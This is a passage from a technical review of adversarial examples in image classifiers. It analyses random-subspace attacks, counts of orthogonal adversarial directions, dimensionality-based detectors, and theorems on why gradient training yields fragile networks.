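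$$\varepsilon\left(\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

A random set of $k$ of the $d$ values contains on average a fraction $k/d$ of the full sum, and taking the $q$-th root gives $(k/d)^{1/q}$. Under ℓ∞, every allowed pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, so the effect is proportional to $k$. Under ℓ2, an attacker who changes fewer values can move each one further for the same total length, which makes up for part of the loss.

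The ℓ∞ exponent depends on choosing pixels rather than general directions. The derivation assumes that a vector's ℓp norm can be computed from its $k$ coordinates in $V$ alone. This is true when $V$ is a set of pixels, but not under ℓ∞ when $V$ is tilted relative to the pixel axes. A vector in a uniformly random subspace changes all $d$ pixel values a little, so it uses an ℓ∞ budget much more efficiently. If the entries of $w$ look like Gaussian noise, an attacker with 1% of the dimensions then needs at most about 40 times the full-space budget, rather than 100 times. The law must also break down for ℓ∞ budgets above 1, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a larger budget has no further effect.

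The law fails for $p=1$, where $q$ is infinite and the exponent is zero, so the formula predicts that the number of available pixel values makes no difference. In the linear model, the best ℓ1 attack puts the whole budget on the value with the largest $|w_i|$, and a random set usually leaves that value out. Godfrey and colleagues therefore replaced $(k/d)^{1/q}$ with an estimate of how much smaller the largest of $k$ Gaussian entries is than the largest of $d$. With 1,500 of 150,528 values available, the estimate implies a budget about 1.3 times larger than with all of them. On MNIST, this correction worked reasonably well for the smallest $k$ but overcorrected for low to medium $k$. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the largest ℓ1 budgets, which suggests that the attack was failing and makes the ℓ1 results hard to interpret.

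Godfrey and colleagues take the agreement for $p>1$ as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. The linear model explains their curves well, but linear behaviour near each image does not determine whether the gradients at different images have anything in common.

### The random subspace as a control

The derivation treats each image separately, averaging over subspaces for a single normal $u$, so the average success rate depends only on how far each image is from its boundary. The law applies equally to a linear classifier, for which $R_{\text{grad}}=1$, and to a sphere of radius $1{,}000\rho$ with inputs spread evenly around it, for which $R_{\text{grad}}=d$ (at $d/k=100$, such a sphere meets the curvature condition). Success in a small random subspace therefore follows from a budget much larger than $\rho$ and is not evidence that gradients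 have low rank.

How large a subspace does an attacker need? She succeeds on a typical image when $\rho\sqrt{d/k}\le\varepsilon$, which means

$$k\ \ge\ \alpha^2d .$$

For CaffeNet, $\alpha$ is about 0.026 and $\alpha^2d\approx100$, so an attacker who can pick the best vector for each image would need only about 100 random dimensions to fool the network on a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment was informative about the normals because it compared random vectors from the span of their 100 singular vectors with random vectors of the same norm from the whole space. Finding only that the span contains an adversarial perturbation for most images would have shown nothing about the normals, since a random subspace of the same dimension would be expected to contain one too.

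The same caution applies to SimBA, an attack along random directions. Dohmatob and colleagues report that it perturbs as few as 1,665 coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

A subspace is evidence of shared structure if it does much better than a random one of the same dimension. If it captures a share $s$ of every gradient's squared length, the required budget is $\rho/\sqrt s$, compared with $\rho\sqrt{d/k}$ for a random subspace. With $s=0.5$, $k=1{,}500$ and $d=150{,}528$, these are $1.4\rho$ and $10\rho$. A comparison at a budget of $20\rho$ would miss this difference, because perturbations in either subspace would fool the model on nearly every image. It is safer to compare the shortest successful perturbations, as Fawzi and colleagues did, on images that were not used to choose the subspace. Shared curvature can also shorten these perturbations,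 so attributing the advantage to gradient directions requires measuring the projected gradients.

A random subspace does not make gradients easier to estimate either. The expected squared cosine for $q$ measured directions inside a subspace is $sq/k$. A random subspace has $s=k/d$ on average, which gives $q/d$, the same as in the full space. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, cite the 2016 theorem as a reason to search for perturbations in a subspace, but they use one spanned by 75×75 smooth, low-frequency patterns rather than a random one. They chose this size by trying several on 250 training images. After about 10,000 queries, the typical perturbation was 15% to 37% shorter than with a search of the full space, depending on the network. A random subspace of the same size would have given no such improvement on average, so the advantage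 must come from using low frequencies.

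## How many independent directions fool a single image

An attacker who is allowed large perturbations can fool a classifier on the same image in many ways. Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that each change the predicted class. On MNIST they found about 44 per image, of which about 25 also fooled a second network, and they concluded that transferable adversarial examples form a space of about 25 dimensions. A classifier with a single gradient direction would give much the same count, so the count does not measure the dimension of the gradient subspace.

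### The counting lemma

The method, which Tramèr and colleagues call the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace, starts from the gradient $g$ of the loss at one image. If the class changes once the loss has risen by $\gamma$, then to first order a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ needs a cosine with $g$ of at least

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

For a linear score, $\gamma/\|g\|$ is the boundary distance $\rho$, so this is the distance-to-budget ratio again. (The 2017 preprint prints the fraction upside down and also reverses its remark on how the count depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. The lemma itself is correct.)

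The lemma states that at most $\lfloor1/\alpha^2\rfloor$ orthonormal vectors can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$, and that this many exist if the space has enough dimensions. To prove the limit, let $u=g/\|g\|$ and suppose that $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are orthonormal with $u\cdot r_i\ge\alpha$. The squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so

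$$1\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^k(u\cdot r_i)^2\ \ge\ k\alpha^2 ,$$

and therefore $k\le1/\alpha^2$. To reach the limit, take $k=\lfloor1/\alpha^2\rfloor$ orthonormal vectors $e_1,\dots,e_k$ in any position and form $z=(e_1+\dots+e_k)/\sqrt k$. This vector has length 1, and its cosine with each $e_i$ is $1/\sqrt k$, which is at least $\alpha$. Rotating the whole arrangement until $z$ points along $u$ gives the required vectors. For $k=3$, they are like the three edges that meet at the corner of a cube, each of which has a cosine of 0.58 with the cube's diagonal.

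The number of orthogonal perturbations that fool the model on a single image grows with the square of the maximum perturbation length, so doubling that length quadruples the number.

In practice, $\gamma$ is unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image, built the vectors for each value, and kept the set in which the most perturbations fooled the network. They counted the perturbations that succeeded rather than those the first-order formula predicts.

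### Counts on MNIST

The MNIST experiments limited perturbations to a norm of $\varepsilon=5$, which is large given that a typical MNIST digit has a norm of about 9. The gradient for each image came from the source network, and the perturbations were then tested on the target network, which had a different architecture, to count how many transferred. The table gives averages per image, including those for two other search methods.

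| Networks | Search method | Orthogonal perturbations that fool the source | Of these, also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Quadratic approximation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The gap between 1 and 44 comes from how each method searches. The quadratic method finds the best perturbation, then repeatedly finds the best one perpendicular to those already found. The first points almost exactly along the gradient, so all later ones have a cosine near zero with the gradient and are not adversarial. The gradient-aligned method divides the gradient evenly among its vectors, so that each is aligned with it just enough to be adversarial. The convex method searches only the region around the image in which a ReLU network is exactly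 linear, which is often too small to contain many adversarial perturbations.

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the successful ones. For the fully connected networks, these fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the target model in 89%. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%.

If there were only two classes and the boundary were flat, at most half of an even sample of the span could succeed, because the span contains the negative of every perturbation. With 44 dimensions and the smallest sufficient budget, only about 16% would. If the sampling instead adds the perturbations with positive weights and rescales the sum to length 5, the cosine with the gradient is never below $1/\sqrt{44}$, and a flat boundary gives 100%. The reported rate of 99% thus suggests positive weights or boundaries that curve around the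 image.

Tramèr et al. later described the set as a cone rather than a subspace in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), because a subspace must include the zero perturbation, which doesn't fool the model.

### The same count from a linear classifier

An average of 44.28 directions corresponds to $\alpha=1/\sqrt{44.28}\approx0.15$. With a budget of 5, a linear classifier, for which $R_{\text{grad}}=1$, also has about 44 such directions if its boundary lies 0.75 from the image. The count would be about 11 with half the budget and 177 with twice the budget, though the gradients would be the same. The lower count for the convolutional networks corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.26$, or a boundary 1.28 away, so it is not evidence that their gradients occupy fewer directions.

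A direct measurement of the boundary distance doesn't quite match these numbers. For a similar fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues moved each test image along its gradient and found that the class changed at an average distance of 1.64. That makes $\alpha$ about 0.33 and predicts only nine directions.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from averaging, because the count depends on $1/\rho^2$ and images very near the boundary raise the average disproportionately. The most vulnerable images had over 200 directions each. If the distances followed a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1.64, a typical spread of a factor of two either way would raise the average count to 44. A boundary that curves towards the image would also raise the count, as would having ten classes, since different perturbations can cross different boundaries.

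The number that transfer depends in addition on how similar two networks are at the same image. Suppose both networks are linear with the same $\alpha$, and let $c$ be the cosine between their gradients $u_1$ and $u_2$ (scaled to length one). A perturbation direction that fools both has a component of at least $2\alpha$ along $u_1+u_2$, whose squared length is $2+2c$. The argument from the lemma then allows at most

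$$\left\lfloor\frac{1+c}{2\alpha^2}\right\rfloor$$

orthogonal perturbations that fool both. With $\alpha=0.15$, this is 44 for identical gradients and still 22 for perpendicular ones.

But an attacker needs both gradients to reach that maximum, and Tramèr and colleagues built their perturbations from the source's gradient alone. Such perturbations have an average cosine of only $c/\sqrt k$ with the target's gradient. If the two gradients had been nearly perpendicular, hardly any perturbations would have transferred, so the 24.87 that did are good evidence that the networks have similar gradients at each image. This agrees with their finding that the two networks' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart along adversarial directions.

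Two networks can share adversarial perturbations at each image even if those perturbations differ from image to image. For example, two identical copies of a network share every adversarial perturbation, even if the network's gradients at different images span all $d$ dimensions.

### ImageNet and the ℓ∞ norm

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extends the lemma to ℓ∞ budgets. A randomised construction gives $k$ orthogonal perturbations of ℓ∞ norm $\varepsilon$, each of which raises the loss by at least $\varepsilon\|g\|_1/\sqrt k$ in expectation, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The best single perturbation raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so the bound for $k$ orthogonal directions is again smaller by a factor of $\sqrt k$.

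Tramèr and his co-authors applied this to 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, with budgets of up to 16/256 and a search limit of 100 directions. For a standard Inception-v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions. For an adversarially trained version at budgets of 10/256 and above, about 80% of the images had none, and most of the rest had at least 90.

Images with a count of zero may still be vulnerable, because the counting method uses the gradient at the original image and misses perturbations that the gradient doesn't point towards. Training on single-step attacks had left this network with misleading gradients close to the data. At 16/256, a single gradient step made it misclassify 26.6% of test images, but taking a small random step first raised this to 64.8%.

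### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, describe adversarial regions by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Among points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours. In three dimensions, it multiplies the number by eight. If $F(r)$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point, the local intrinsic dimensionality there is

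$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F$ is proportional to $r^m$. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is large when all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

Ma and colleagues expected dimensionality to be higher around adversarial examples, because natural images occupy few dimensions while a perturbation can use every pixel. They estimated the dimensionality in each layer of a network, using the layer's outputs as coordinates, and trained a detector on these estimates. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for small successful perturbations. The detector ranked a random adversarial image above a random clean or noisy one 98.9%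 of the time, compared with 93.8% for the best alternative. Against a simple one-step attack, their detector did so 82.4% of the time.

But a useful detector need not measure the dimension of an adversarial region. Ma and colleagues took the neighbours from normal images, typically the nearest 20 out of 100, so their estimate describes how natural data are arranged as seen from an adversarial image. A point that merely lies off the data can score high. Suppose the data fill an $m$-dimensional flat sheet evenly and the point is at height $h$ above it. The neighbours within distance $r$ then lie in a disc of radius $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$, and

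$$\frac{rF'(r)}{F(r)}=\frac{m\,r^2}{r^2-h^2}.$$

For a two-dimensional sheet and $r=1.1h$, the estimate is 11.5, even though the example contains no adversarial region. The estimates are also weak evidence about pixel space, because on CIFAR-10 adversarial images could be distinguished only in the network's last, fully connected layers.

*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) showed that the scores also depend heavily on the attack. An attacker can require the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a margin $\kappa$. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples with $\kappa=0$ but only 43% with $\kappa=20$, even when Lu and colleagues trained it on examples with the same margin. When they trained it on a mixture of margins, it caught no more than 45% of the examples from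 any attack. This suggests that the estimates do not measure the dimension of a region, because going further into the region should not make it so much harder to recognise.

Examples made on another network are also hard to detect. On MNIST, with $\kappa=40$ and an attack that favours changing few pixels, about 68% of these examples both fooled the target and escaped detection. Detection rates were even lower on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker evidence because most of the transferred examples failed to fool the target.

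### The region of confident classification

Salvatore and colleagues measured the participation ratio of inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network (94.8% accuracy) assigns to one class with a score above 90%. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

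They argue that this difference causes adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to every image, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. A more robust network should then have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with the participation ratio falling to about 250 for the most robust ones. But the decline starts late, and a network that withstood attack on 43% of test images still had values between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. For one that withstood attack on 71%, the value for deer was 80, and images from that region were recognisable as deer.

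The figures for standard networks depend heavily on how the sampling starts. Each search begins from uniform random noise, which for these networks is so close to the threshold that the search hardly changes the image, and the final samples are still almost pure noise.

How large would the participation ratio be if the samples did not move at all? For $N$ samples of such noise in $d$ dimensions, it is approximately

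$$\frac{Nd}{N+d}.$$

This falls short of $d$ because of the finite-sample bias that *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* aims to correct. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples. For that many, the formula gives 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet. Both are very close to the measured values, so the measurement barely distinguishes a class region from the noise the search started from.

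Other results support the same conclusion. The eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix cluster near 0.1, close to the value for uniform noise, 1/12 (about 0.083). Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Its regions for descriptions of real scenes and for a string of random letters had indistinguishable participation ratios.

They repeated the search from natural images but measured only distances, which were slightly shorter than from noise. For a standard network, the participation ratio of the resulting images would presumably have been close to that of natural images, because the search would hardly have moved these samples either. The same region would then have a dimension of 3,060 or nearer 10, depending on where the search began.

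For standard networks, the experiment shows that a short step leads from almost any noise image to a confident prediction of any class. This result is about distance, which Salvatore and colleagues connect to dimension through a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension $m$ with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a noise image is then $(d-m)/6$, plus a term that vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough. As they acknowledge, dimension alone does not determine distance in general. For a linear classifier, changing the threshold $b$ can move the boundary arbitrarily far away without changing the dimension of either class region.

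The method may also partly explain the correlation with robustness. For the most robust networks, the squared distance between the starting noise and the final image was about 600, more than the 512 expected between two independent noise images. Such a long path can erase the starting noise or outweigh it with larger variations along fewer directions, and either would lower the participation ratio. A distant boundary could therefore cause a low measured dimension rather than result from it. Even so, the value of 250 depends much more on the network than the value of 3,060 does.

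Fort and colleagues found the opposite relationship with their cutting planes. Among many WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and common corruptions. Larger training sets also went with higher dimensions, but averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. Together, the two studies make it hard to treat a low-dimensional class region as a requirement for robustness in general. They don't directly contradict each other, because resistance to random corruption differs from resistance to an attacker, and the search in the cutting planes starts from training images instead of noise.

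### Large class regions with few gradient directions

A participation ratio of 3,060 is compatible with gradients of very low rank, as the earlier example $f(x)=g(Ax)$ with $k=100$ and $d=3{,}072$ shows. Apart from pixel clipping, gradient ascent moves an image only within the span of the 100 rows of $A$. The samples keep their initial noise in the other 2,972 directions. Even if the ascent removed all variation within the span, the participation ratio would still be 2,972.

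The participation ratio of 250 for robust networks is harder to reconcile with a subspace of only 100 directions. If the noise remained in the other 2,972 directions, each of the 100 would need about 50 times the variance of the noise to bring the ratio down that far. The pixel range would just allow this, but only if most pixels were nearly black or nearly white. More probably, the search removes noise from many more than 100 directions, either because the gradients during the search point in more directions or because clipping erases some of the noise.

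## Why training might give gradients shared directions

Pixels affect a network's output only through the first layer, so that layer is the natural place to look for an explanation of why a trained network's gradients would share directions. The size of class regions does not explain why they would.

### The row space of the first layer

Suppose a network multiplies the image by an $m\times d$ matrix $W$, with one row $w_j$ per hidden unit, and then uses only the $m$ results. This is the form $g(Ax)$ with $A=W$, so every input gradient is a combination of the rows of $W$. If $\beta(x)$ is the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to those $m$ numbers,

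$$\nabla f(x)=W^\top\beta(x).$$

If $v_i$ is a right singular vector of $W$ with singular value $\sigma_i$ and left singular vector $p_i$, the gradient's component along $v_i$ is $\sigma_i\,(p_i\cdot\beta(x))$. When a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the gradients therefore tend to lie mostly along the corresponding $v_i$, even if $m$ is larger than $d$ and the rank of $W$ doesn't limit how many dimensions they span.

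Suppose a network has three input pixels and two ReLU units with weights $w_1=(3,1,0)$ and $w_2=(3,-1,0)$, and its output $f$ is the sum of the two units' outputs. The squared singular values of the weight matrix are 18 along the first pixel, 2 along the second and 0 along the third. The gradient of $f$ is $(6,0,0)$ where both units are active and $(3,\pm1,0)$ where only one is, so at least 90% of its squared length lies along the first pixel. For Gaussian inputs, excluding those where both units are off, $R_{\text{grad}}$ is 1.07.

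If $f$ is instead the difference of the two outputs, $W$ stays the same. But where both units are active, the large components cancel and the gradient is $(0,2,0)$. $R_{\text{grad}}$ rises to 1.74, close to the maximum of 2. So a concentrated spectrum in the first layer makes concentrated gradients likely, but later layers can prevent them.

Before training, the rows of $W$ are usually independent random vectors, and $W^\top W$ is on average a multiple of the identity matrix, so the first layer favours no direction in pixel space. (Gradients in Dohmatob and colleagues' network with random weights share a direction because the average of $\beta(x)$ is not zero.) Training changes this. For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_j$ is a number times the image $x$, so without weight decay, every update to every row is a weighted sum of training images.

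### One adversarial direction for a whole training set

The most developed theory concerns two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, $y=\pm1$, and a score

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

It assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a logistic or exponential loss. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that once such a network classifies all training examples correctly with a small enough loss, its weights $\theta$ grow without limit while their direction converges. The limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem

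$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for all }i .$$

At a stationary point, each row has the form

$$w_j=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi_{ij}\,x_i ,$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is off. The weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ can be positive only if $y_if(x_i)$ is exactly 1. These conditions, known as the KKT conditions, need not identify the best solution, but they do place every row of $W$ in the span of the training images.

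Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a small example to show how a preference for small weights can make a network fragile. The training set consists of $d$ perpendicular points $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate direction, and half of them have each label. One network has a unit for each point, with $w_j=2x_j/d$ and $b_j=-1$. Each point activates only its own unit and lies $\sqrt d/2$ from the region where any other unit becomes active, so no smaller perturbation changes its class. A second network, with $w_j=x_j/d$ and $b_j=0$, gives the same scores at the training points with smaller weights. But each point lies at the threshold of all the other units, and moving it towards all points of the opposite class at once activates half the units. A perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ then changes the score from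 1 to −1. For $d=3{,}072$, changing a point's class in the first network takes a perturbation of length at least 27.7.

In the robust network, the gradient at $x_i$ points along $x_i$ alone, so $R_{\text{grad}}=d$. In the other network, a little random noise on the inputs activates about half of the remaining units at each point. About half of every gradient's squared length then lies along the single direction $\sum_i y_ix_i$, and $R_{\text{grad}}$ is about 4. Both weight matrices have flat spectra, because their rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the concentration comes entirely from which units are active together.

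Vardi and colleagues' theorem extends the fragile case to every stationary point, whatever the width of the network. It assumes $n$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular, with

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1\right)}.$$

Adding or subtracting a single vector along $\sum_i y_ix_i$, depending on the label, changes the predicted class of every training point. The vector's length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$, where $c$ is the share of examples in the smaller class. For random points, the condition holds only for up to about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples.

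Experiments suggest this limit is not essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ in one shared direction changed the class of all of them. Since the labels were random, this direction can't reflect a meaningful pattern in the data. However, training was unusually thorough, with a steadily rising learning rate and a final loss below $10^{-30}$.

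### Clusters and new examples

The 2022 theorem covers training points only. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new examples, for data that form clusters. Each of $k$ clusters has a mean $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a label $y_j$, and an example is its cluster's mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. The training set has at least $k\ln^2d$ examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability, and the means must be nearly perpendicular:

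$$k\left(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\right)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

Under these assumptions, gradient flow that reaches a small enough loss converges to a network that classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But subtracting a single vector from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones makes the network misclassify nearly all of them. This vector points along $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ and has length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c$ is the share of clusters in the smaller class. A network with one unit per cluster also classifies the original data correctly, but a perturbation must be longer than $\sqrt d/8$ to make it misclassify an example.

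The proof compares the trained network with a linear classifier. In the robust construction, only one unit is active near each cluster, and it responds to that cluster's mean alone. The linear score $w\cdot x$, with $w=\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$, instead combines all the means. It is about 1 or −1 at each mean, but its gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a perturbation of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to change the class. Frei and colleagues use the KKT conditions to show that the positive units of a trained network together have components of similar size along all positive clusters, and the negative units along all negative ones. The trained network is not linear, but a step of length $s$ along $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ still changes its score by at least a constant times $s\sqrt{c^2k/d}$, and the score is bounded by a constant.

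The vector depends only on the data distribution, so the same vector fools every network that satisfies the theorem's conditions. This would explain why universal perturbations exist and transfer between models, at least in this setting.

With the stated constants, the assumptions are far from image data. If $\sigma=1$, the condition fails even for a single cluster at $d=150{,}528$, and two clusters would need about 1.4 million input values. With exactly perpendicular means and much weaker noise, $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, it allows 9 clusters for $d=3{,}072$ and 309 for $d=150{,}528$. The noise then has length about 1, while the means have lengths of about 55 and 388, respectively. The constants can probably be improved a lot, but real classes are not small, nearly perpendicular clusters. The condition also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, though Frei and colleagues conjecture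 that separability is not essential.

### Averaging the clusters or learning each one

The theorem of Frei and colleagues establishes one effective direction but doesn't determine how much of each gradient lies along it, which depends on what the hidden units learn.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, explain why units would learn an average. When the initial weights are very small, the network's scores are near zero at first, so every example has about the same influence on the weights. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards

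$$\sum_i y_i\,x_i\,p\,[\cos(x_i,w)]^{p-1},$$

where the sum runs over the examples that activate it and $p=1$ for an ordinary ReLU. Values of $p$ above 1 describe a modified activation, pReLU, which for inputs of length 1 multiplies the ReLU's output by $[\cos(x,w)]^{p-1}$ and so penalises units that point away from the example.

Suppose the unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one positive cluster centre and 0.3 with another. An ordinary ReLU is pulled equally towards both centres, so its direction moves towards their average. With $p=3$, the pulls are proportional to the squared cosines, a ratio of 4 to 1, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre. With $p=2$, the ratio of the pulls is 2 to 1, which matches the ratio of the unit's current components, so that ratio does not change.

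Min and Vidal prove this early tendency for $p=1$ and for $p\ge3$, on a training set that contains just the cluster centres. They also prove that, for centres of length 1, a classifier built from the two class averages fails against perturbations slightly longer than $1/\sqrt k$, while one with a unit for each centre withstands lengths up to nearly $\sqrt2/2$ when $p\ge2$. They conjecture that training ends at the first classifier when $p=1$ and at the second when $p$ is between 3 and some upper limit. Experiments with 2,000-unit networks on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. pReLU networks were more robust than ReLU networks at classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, but their units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

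In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the conjecture for ordinary ReLUs. They fix the output weights, use small initial weights and exactly perpendicular clusters, and follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps. Every hidden unit then converges to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres, with an error small enough that the network behaves like one with only two units. This happens even though a robust solution exists that uses each cluster separately.

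The result implies that the gradient rank $R_{\text{grad}}$ is between 1 and 2, however many clusters there are. Each row of $W$ is close to one of two vectors, so every gradient lies almost entirely in the plane they span.

Li and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict the cluster instead of the class, then added up the cluster probabilities within each class to recover the original two-class decision. They proved that each unit in this network aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the smallest successful perturbation grows from order $\sqrt{d/k}$ to order $\sqrt d$. With many clusters, the gradient at an input points mostly along its own cluster's centre, so $R_{\text{grad}}$ rises to nearly $k$. The more robust network therefore has more gradient directions in this example. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that fits the finer labels with almost no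 loss, so robustness depends on gradient descent finding the solution with separate centres as well as on the labels.

The proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$. Ignoring constants, that allows at most three clusters for $d=150{,}528$. The paper's simulation with ten clusters and $d=3{,}072$ violates this condition but shows the same averaging, so the condition is probably an artefact of the proof.

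Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. Two new layers on top of a pretrained ResNet18 learned averages when trained on the two groups and separate class directions when trained on all ten classes. But the inputs to these layers were features from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, not pixels. When they trained ResNet18 from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two-class decision was more robust with ten-class labels than with two-class labels. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is indirect because they measured robustness, not the directions of the pixel gradients.

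### Functions of a few projections

Besides clusters, a task can favour a few directions by having a multi-index target, which is a function $g(Ax)$ of a few projections of the input. A single-index target depends on just one projection. A network that learned such a target exactly would have low-rank gradients because the target's own gradients are low-rank. Training examples alone can't guarantee exact learning, since many functions agree with the target on the examples and differ elsewhere.

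Weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights during training, can favour functions of this kind. Suppose the network computes $Wx$ in two linear steps, $W=UV$, with weight decay on both. For a given $W$, the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2)$ is the sum of the singular values of $W$. The singular values $(1, 1)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ have the same sum of squares, but the minimum penalty is 2 for the first pair and about 1.41 for the second. When both fit the data equally well, training therefore favours the more concentrated spectrum. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work on this bias of ReLU networks with linear layers towards single- and multi-index models.

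Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a more general link between weights and gradients. They define the average gradient outer product over $n$ training examples as

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Its leading eigenvectors span the gradient subspace, except that steep gradients count for more than they do in $M$. (Cui and colleagues' matrix has the same form, with the loss in place of the output.) Radhakrishnan and colleagues' hypothesis, the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz, is that a trained fully connected network satisfies

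$$W^\top W\propto G,$$

and that the same holds in each later layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's inputs. If the hypothesis is right, training gives the largest weights to the directions that most affect the output. The first layer's singular vectors would then be the eigenvectors of $G$, and its squared singular values would have the same proportions as the eigenvalues.

The chain rule already gives $G=W^\top BW$, where $B$ is the average of $\beta(x)\beta(x)^\top$. So $G$ is proportional to $W^\top W$ whenever $B$ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise the proportionality can fail, as in the example where subtracting one unit from another cancels their large components.

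For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the entries of $W^\top W$ and $G$. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlations were above 0.85. They proved the hypothesis only for special procedures that train one layer at a time. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) states a version in which $W^\top W$ is proportional to a power of $G$, and uses the square root. With the square root, a ratio of 10 to 1 between two squared singular values of $W$ implies a ratio of 100 to 1 between the eigenvalues of $G$, so the gradients are more concentrated than the weights.

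We can infer little about the smaller eigenvalues from high correlations between such matrices. Suppose one matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1, and another has the same leading eigenvector and eigenvalue plus a thousand further eigenvalues of 0.001. Those further eigenvalues make up half of the second matrix's eigenvalue sum, but the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.9995. The Pearson correlation that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report is the cosine similarity after subtracting each matrix's average entry. Their results are good evidence that the leading directions agree, but not that a small subspace contains most of the gradients' squared length.

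Some of their experiments show networks relying on very little of the image. In one, every picture of a truck had a small gold star in the corner and every picture of an aeroplane had a black one. The large diagonal entries of both $W^\top W$ and $G$ corresponded to the star's pixels. In another, the researchers kept only the 2% of pixels with the largest diagonal entries of $W^\top W$, 553 in all, and retrained networks on the masked face images, which often improved accuracy. The ansatz does not require such concentration, however, because a network trained on a task that depended equally on all pixels could satisfy it with a flat spectrum.

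### Directions outside the data

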